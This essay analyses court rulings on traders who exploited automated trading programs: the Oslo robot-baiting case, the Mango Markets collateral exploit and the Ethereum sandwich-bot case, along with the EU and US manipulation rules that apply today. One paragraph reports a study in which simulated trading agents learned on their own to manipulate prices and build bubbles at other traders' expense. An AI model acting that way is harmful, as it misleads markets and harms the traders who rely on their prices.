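Oslo's district court convicted both day traders in October 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated NOK 165,000 and NOK 105,000. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and on May 2, 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals by three votes to two.

All five judges of Norway's Supreme Court agreed that the trades met the wording of the country's ban on market manipulation, which was based on a 2003 EU directive. The ban covered trades that gave misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades that secured a price at an "abnormal or artificial" level. Judge Webster, who wrote the lead opinion, reasoned that these traders had bought small lots to create a price swing, while ordinary speculators try to profit from swings. The price was artificial because it came from the robot's automatic response instead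 of normal supply and demand.

It didn't matter that the false prices were brief. Webster cited a 2011 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time. In that case, a trader had pushed a share down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares in that second. The price soon settled at €80.15.

Webster nevertheless voted to acquit, though with doubt. The ban's wording also covers plenty of accepted trading, so she applied an unwritten exception for conduct that lawmakers had not meant to punish. One of her examples was a respected investor who buys a share expecting others to follow, then sells once they have raised the price. Wallets that lure copy-trading agents work in much the same way, although Webster assumed that the investor did nothing else to mislead anyone.

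She thought the most important questions were how other market participants judged the conduct and whether it had harmed the market or could have. The traders had clearly meant to move the price and had no respectable purpose for doing so. But the court's experts and many market participants considered the method generally acceptable. The traders had acted openly and given no false information. They were small traders, and the price swings ended when they stopped trading. Their trading had also led Timber Hill to drop an irrational pricing rule.

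Webster also said that a firm may sensibly use a simple program and accept losing some money to people who work out its pattern, if a better program would cost more than those losses. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a machine's fixed behaviour.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because a shop that keeps its goods on open shelves also accepts some theft, and the theft is still a crime. The traders' better argument is that they traded with the robot only at prices it had offered.

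Judge Tønder, writing for the two dissenters, thought the traders had no legitimate reason for what they did, because they created artificial prices solely to profit from them. If they had wanted to expose a weakness in the robot, they could have told the financial regulator, but they exploited it for months. Tønder also rejected the comparison with an incompetent human trader, because a human would soon notice the losses and stop. The robot would continue, and the market would keep getting false prices, until the people responsible for the robot noticed.

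The dissenters gave little weight to the traders' size or to the industry's tolerance, which the regulator had never endorsed. They were also less sure that only Timber Hill had suffered. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets, part of a large Norwegian bank, had contacted the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

Webster's two conclusions about other traders are hard to reconcile. When she applied the wording of the ban, she thought the activity could have led others to believe there was special interest in the shares. Only a trained observer could see what was happening, partly because the records showed only that the orders came through the same broker. But when she decided whether to punish the traders, she relied on the experts' view that others had received no misleading signal about the price. The vote was three to two and the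 lead judge had doubts, so the case is weak support for anyone who wants to do the same today.

### Borrowing from Mango Markets

In 2024, a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (fraud committed through electronic communications). On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions.

The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to New York that prosecutors relied on. A contractor for AscendEX, an exchange Eisenberg had used to push up the price of Mango's token, MNGO, had staff in Manhattan who helped detect the trading. An investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw MNGO. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the alleged crimes. A venue error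 doesn't clear the defendant, and Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the Justice Department would have to decide whether to prosecute the two charges again.

The judge overturned the wire fraud conviction for the same reason, but he also acquitted Eisenberg on that count because he found no false statement. Prosecutors had argued that by using Mango's "borrow" function, Eisenberg implied that his collateral was valuable. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge answered that the platform itself had measured the collateral. Mango had no terms of service, and he saw no evidence that "borrow" carried an obligation to repay, so the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral".

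In its appeal brief, filed on December 22, 2025, the government argues that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. It also relies on Mango's user guide, which told borrowers they had to pay interest and keep their account's "health ratio" above zero until they had repaid. The guide is probably the better evidence, because it described what borrowing on Mango involved. But the defence can reply that a health ratio only determines when a program may seize the collateral. On many blockchain lending programs, a borrower can walk away from a loan and lose only the collateral.

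The ruling did not approve everything Eisenberg had done. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge considered Mango's code relevant only to conduct on Mango. He assessed the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other exchanges by its effect on the wider market. This distinction matters for most attacks on oracles, because the attacker usually moves a price in one place to exploit a program in another, and cannot use that program's code to justify the purchases that moved the price.

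No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

### Baiting the sandwich bots

Prosecutors charged the Peraire-Bueno brothers with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. The charges did not include market manipulation, so the case depended on proving deception.

The jurors could not agree on a verdict. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025, after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Three days later, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reported. The brothers asked Clarke to acquit them instead.

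At a hearing in 2026, the two sides argued over whether a pending order is a promise. According to DL News, prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots by replacing purchases with sales, and had deceived the relay software with an invalid signature. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, Patrick Looby, replied that the bait orders contained no promise about their position in the block. Ethereum and the relay software had no terms of service either.

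Clarke asked whether the network's penalty for the invalid signature worked like a rule. Looby called it a "disincentive". A financial penalty can punish something forbidden, as a parking fine does, or charge for something allowed, as a cancellation fee does. Prosecutors had a stronger point: according to the relay software's specifications, it was designed to stop validators from changing blocks. But a specification describes what software should do, and a user does not necessarily promise to help it do that.

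On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted both brothers. According to The Jerusalem Post, she found that they had misrepresented nothing in their trades and had not traded on a regulated market whose rules forbade such behaviour. She stressed that she was not deciding whether their conduct was moral, or whether it broke a law they had not been charged under.

This acquittal is almost certainly final. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after the jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial. They can appeal Eisenberg's acquittal because his jury found him guilty, and a higher court could restore that verdict without a new trial.

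Both American rulings came from trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The rulings also do not mean that people can freely take money from blockchain programs. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that another Manhattan jury took only about two hours to convict a consultant of fraud and money laundering, on charges that the consultant had stolen more than $53 million from a crypto exchange.

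### Can anyone deceive a program?

In their appeal against Eisenberg's acquittal, prosecutors compare Mango's program to software that banks use to approve loans. Someone who enters a false income on a bank's website can commit fraud even if no employee reads the form. The prosecutors add that people controlled Mango's program and could change or pause it, as those people did after the attack.

The comparison with a loan applicant shows that lying to a program instead of a person is no defence, but it doesn't show that Eisenberg lied. The applicant supplies a false figure, whereas Eisenberg let the program look up a real price.

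The judge went further and accepted that Mango had measured the "actual value" of the collateral. That is questionable, because the program measured the market price, which Eisenberg's own purchases had raised about 24-fold. A higher court could accept that the price was real and still find that raising it in order to borrow against the collateral misrepresented what the collateral was worth.

### When an order counts as a statement

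An order to buy 100 shares at a given price means at least that the buyer will take them at that price. Whether it also implies that the buyer wants the shares, or won't cancel the order a moment later, depends partly on the market.

American courts have found that orders on futures exchanges can be deceptive. In *United States v. Chanu* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the wire fraud convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders who had placed orders for precious-metals futures that they meant to cancel. Other traders could have accepted the orders before they were cancelled, but the court still treated them as deceptive because they gave a false picture of supply and demand.

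The bait orders on Ethereum were also real, pending orders that their owners allegedly didn't want executed as they appeared. Clarke's reference to a regulated market helps explain the different result. A trader on a futures exchange can expect others to follow rules against false orders, but the owners of sandwich bots had no such rules to rely on, and their bots made money by trading ahead of other people.

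A venue can therefore change the legal position by writing clear terms. If Mango's terms had required borrowers to repay and banned manipulating collateral prices, Subramanian's main reasons for finding no false statement would not have applied. Terms are much harder to add where no single company runs the market.

### What the trader intended

Intent was easy to establish in the Oslo case because the small purchases made sense only as a way to move the robot's prices. It is harder to establish when someone places a single large order just before a contract settles, because the buyer may be a manipulator, a market maker limiting its risk, or a trader reacting to news.

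The Norwegian rules avoided some of this difficulty by focusing on a trade's effects. Lawmakers had expected intent to be hard to prove. Webster still considered intent, both to distinguish the trades from ordinary speculation and to justify punishment.

American fraud law requires intent to defraud, which is different from knowing that the conduct is illegal. The distinction caused a dispute at the Peraire-Bueno trial, where prosecutors said the brothers could be guilty "even if they didn't know" that they were breaking the law, according to DL News. Coin Center, a crypto policy group, objected in a letter to the court that the prosecution was trying to impose a "novel and alien code of conduct" on validators. Without written rules on what validators may do, it is harder to show that a particular trick was dishonest.

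Software can learn to manipulate a market without being instructed to. The simulated speculators studied by Dou, Goldstein and Ji learned to build bubbles at the expense of trend followers in this way. A rule based on effects could apply to the owner of such a program, but a rule that requires the owner to have intended an artificial price might not, at least until the owner notices what the program is doing and lets it continue.

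### Harm to other traders

Laws on manipulation protect everyone who relies on a market's prices, so causing a loss to one trading agent does not necessarily break them. The majority in the Norwegian case acquitted partly because it saw little risk to anyone except Timber Hill. By that reasoning, Eisenberg's trades were much more serious, because they left Mango's other customers short by more than $110 million. A trader who decides a prediction-market contract by pushing a price also harms everyone on the losing side.

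A legal test based on harm to the market favours attackers who target a single trading agent in a thinly traded asset. Such assets are the cheapest to manipulate, so the attack is more likely to succeed, and they have the fewest other traders to mislead, so the attacker has a better defence in court.

### The rules today

The Norwegian judgment applied rules that the EU replaced in 2016 with its Market Abuse Regulation, which Norway has since adopted. A separate EU regulation now covers crypto-assets. In the United States, the rules depend on whether the trader traded securities, such as shares, or commodities and derivatives.

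| Rule | What it prohibits | Is intent required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 | Trades or orders in financial instruments that give misleading signals or secure an artificial price | Not by the definition |
| EU Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, Article 91 | Much the same for crypto-assets admitted to trading on a platform in the EU | Not by the definition |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a security's price in order to induce others to buy or sell | Yes |
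| US Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(1) | Manipulative or deceptive schemes involving commodities, futures or swaps | Intent or recklessness |
| US Commodity Exchange Act, section 6(c)(3) | Manipulating the price of a commodity, future or swap | Yes |
| US Commodity Exchange Act, section 4c(a)(5) | Spoofing on a registered exchange | Yes, an intention to cancel |

The Oslo traders would probably find it harder to defend themselves under the current European rules. The Market Abuse Regulation keeps the wording that all five judges thought covered the trades. It also gives examples of manipulation by algorithm, including orders that start or strengthen a trend and so send a misleading signal. A trader can escape the main ban on misleading signals and artificial prices by showing both that the trade had a legitimate reason and that it followed an accepted market practice, which a regulator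 must have approved. A court could still recognize Webster's unwritten exception, but the regulation applies directly across the EU, which strengthens the dissenters' argument for a common standard.

The American securities rule nearly describes an attack on an agent. Someone who repeatedly buys a stock to raise its price by 3%, so that an agent will buy, is moving the price to induce a purchase. It should make little difference that software places the order, since the agent's owner ends up with the shares.

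Manipulation is a more natural charge than fraud for a price push like the one that settled the XRP contract. Under the American rule, prosecutors would have to show that the trader intentionally caused an artificial price and that the asset or contract falls under the Commodity Exchange Act, but not that the trader lied to a bot. A large bet on the outcome, a purchase two minutes before the contract ended and a quick sale afterwards would be strong evidence of intent.

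Regulators can also bring civil cases, where they need to prove only that a violation is more likely than not. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Eisenberg over the Mango trades in 2023.

Some rules apply to the exchange instead of the trader. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a registered futures exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, this makes the choice of settlement price a legal matter as well as a design decision. CFTC Staff Advisory 26-08, issued in 2026, also concerns contracts that are open to manipulation. The listing duty covers only exchanges registered with the CFTC, so a contract on an unregistered blockchain exchange may still settle on a single price taken during thin weekend trading.
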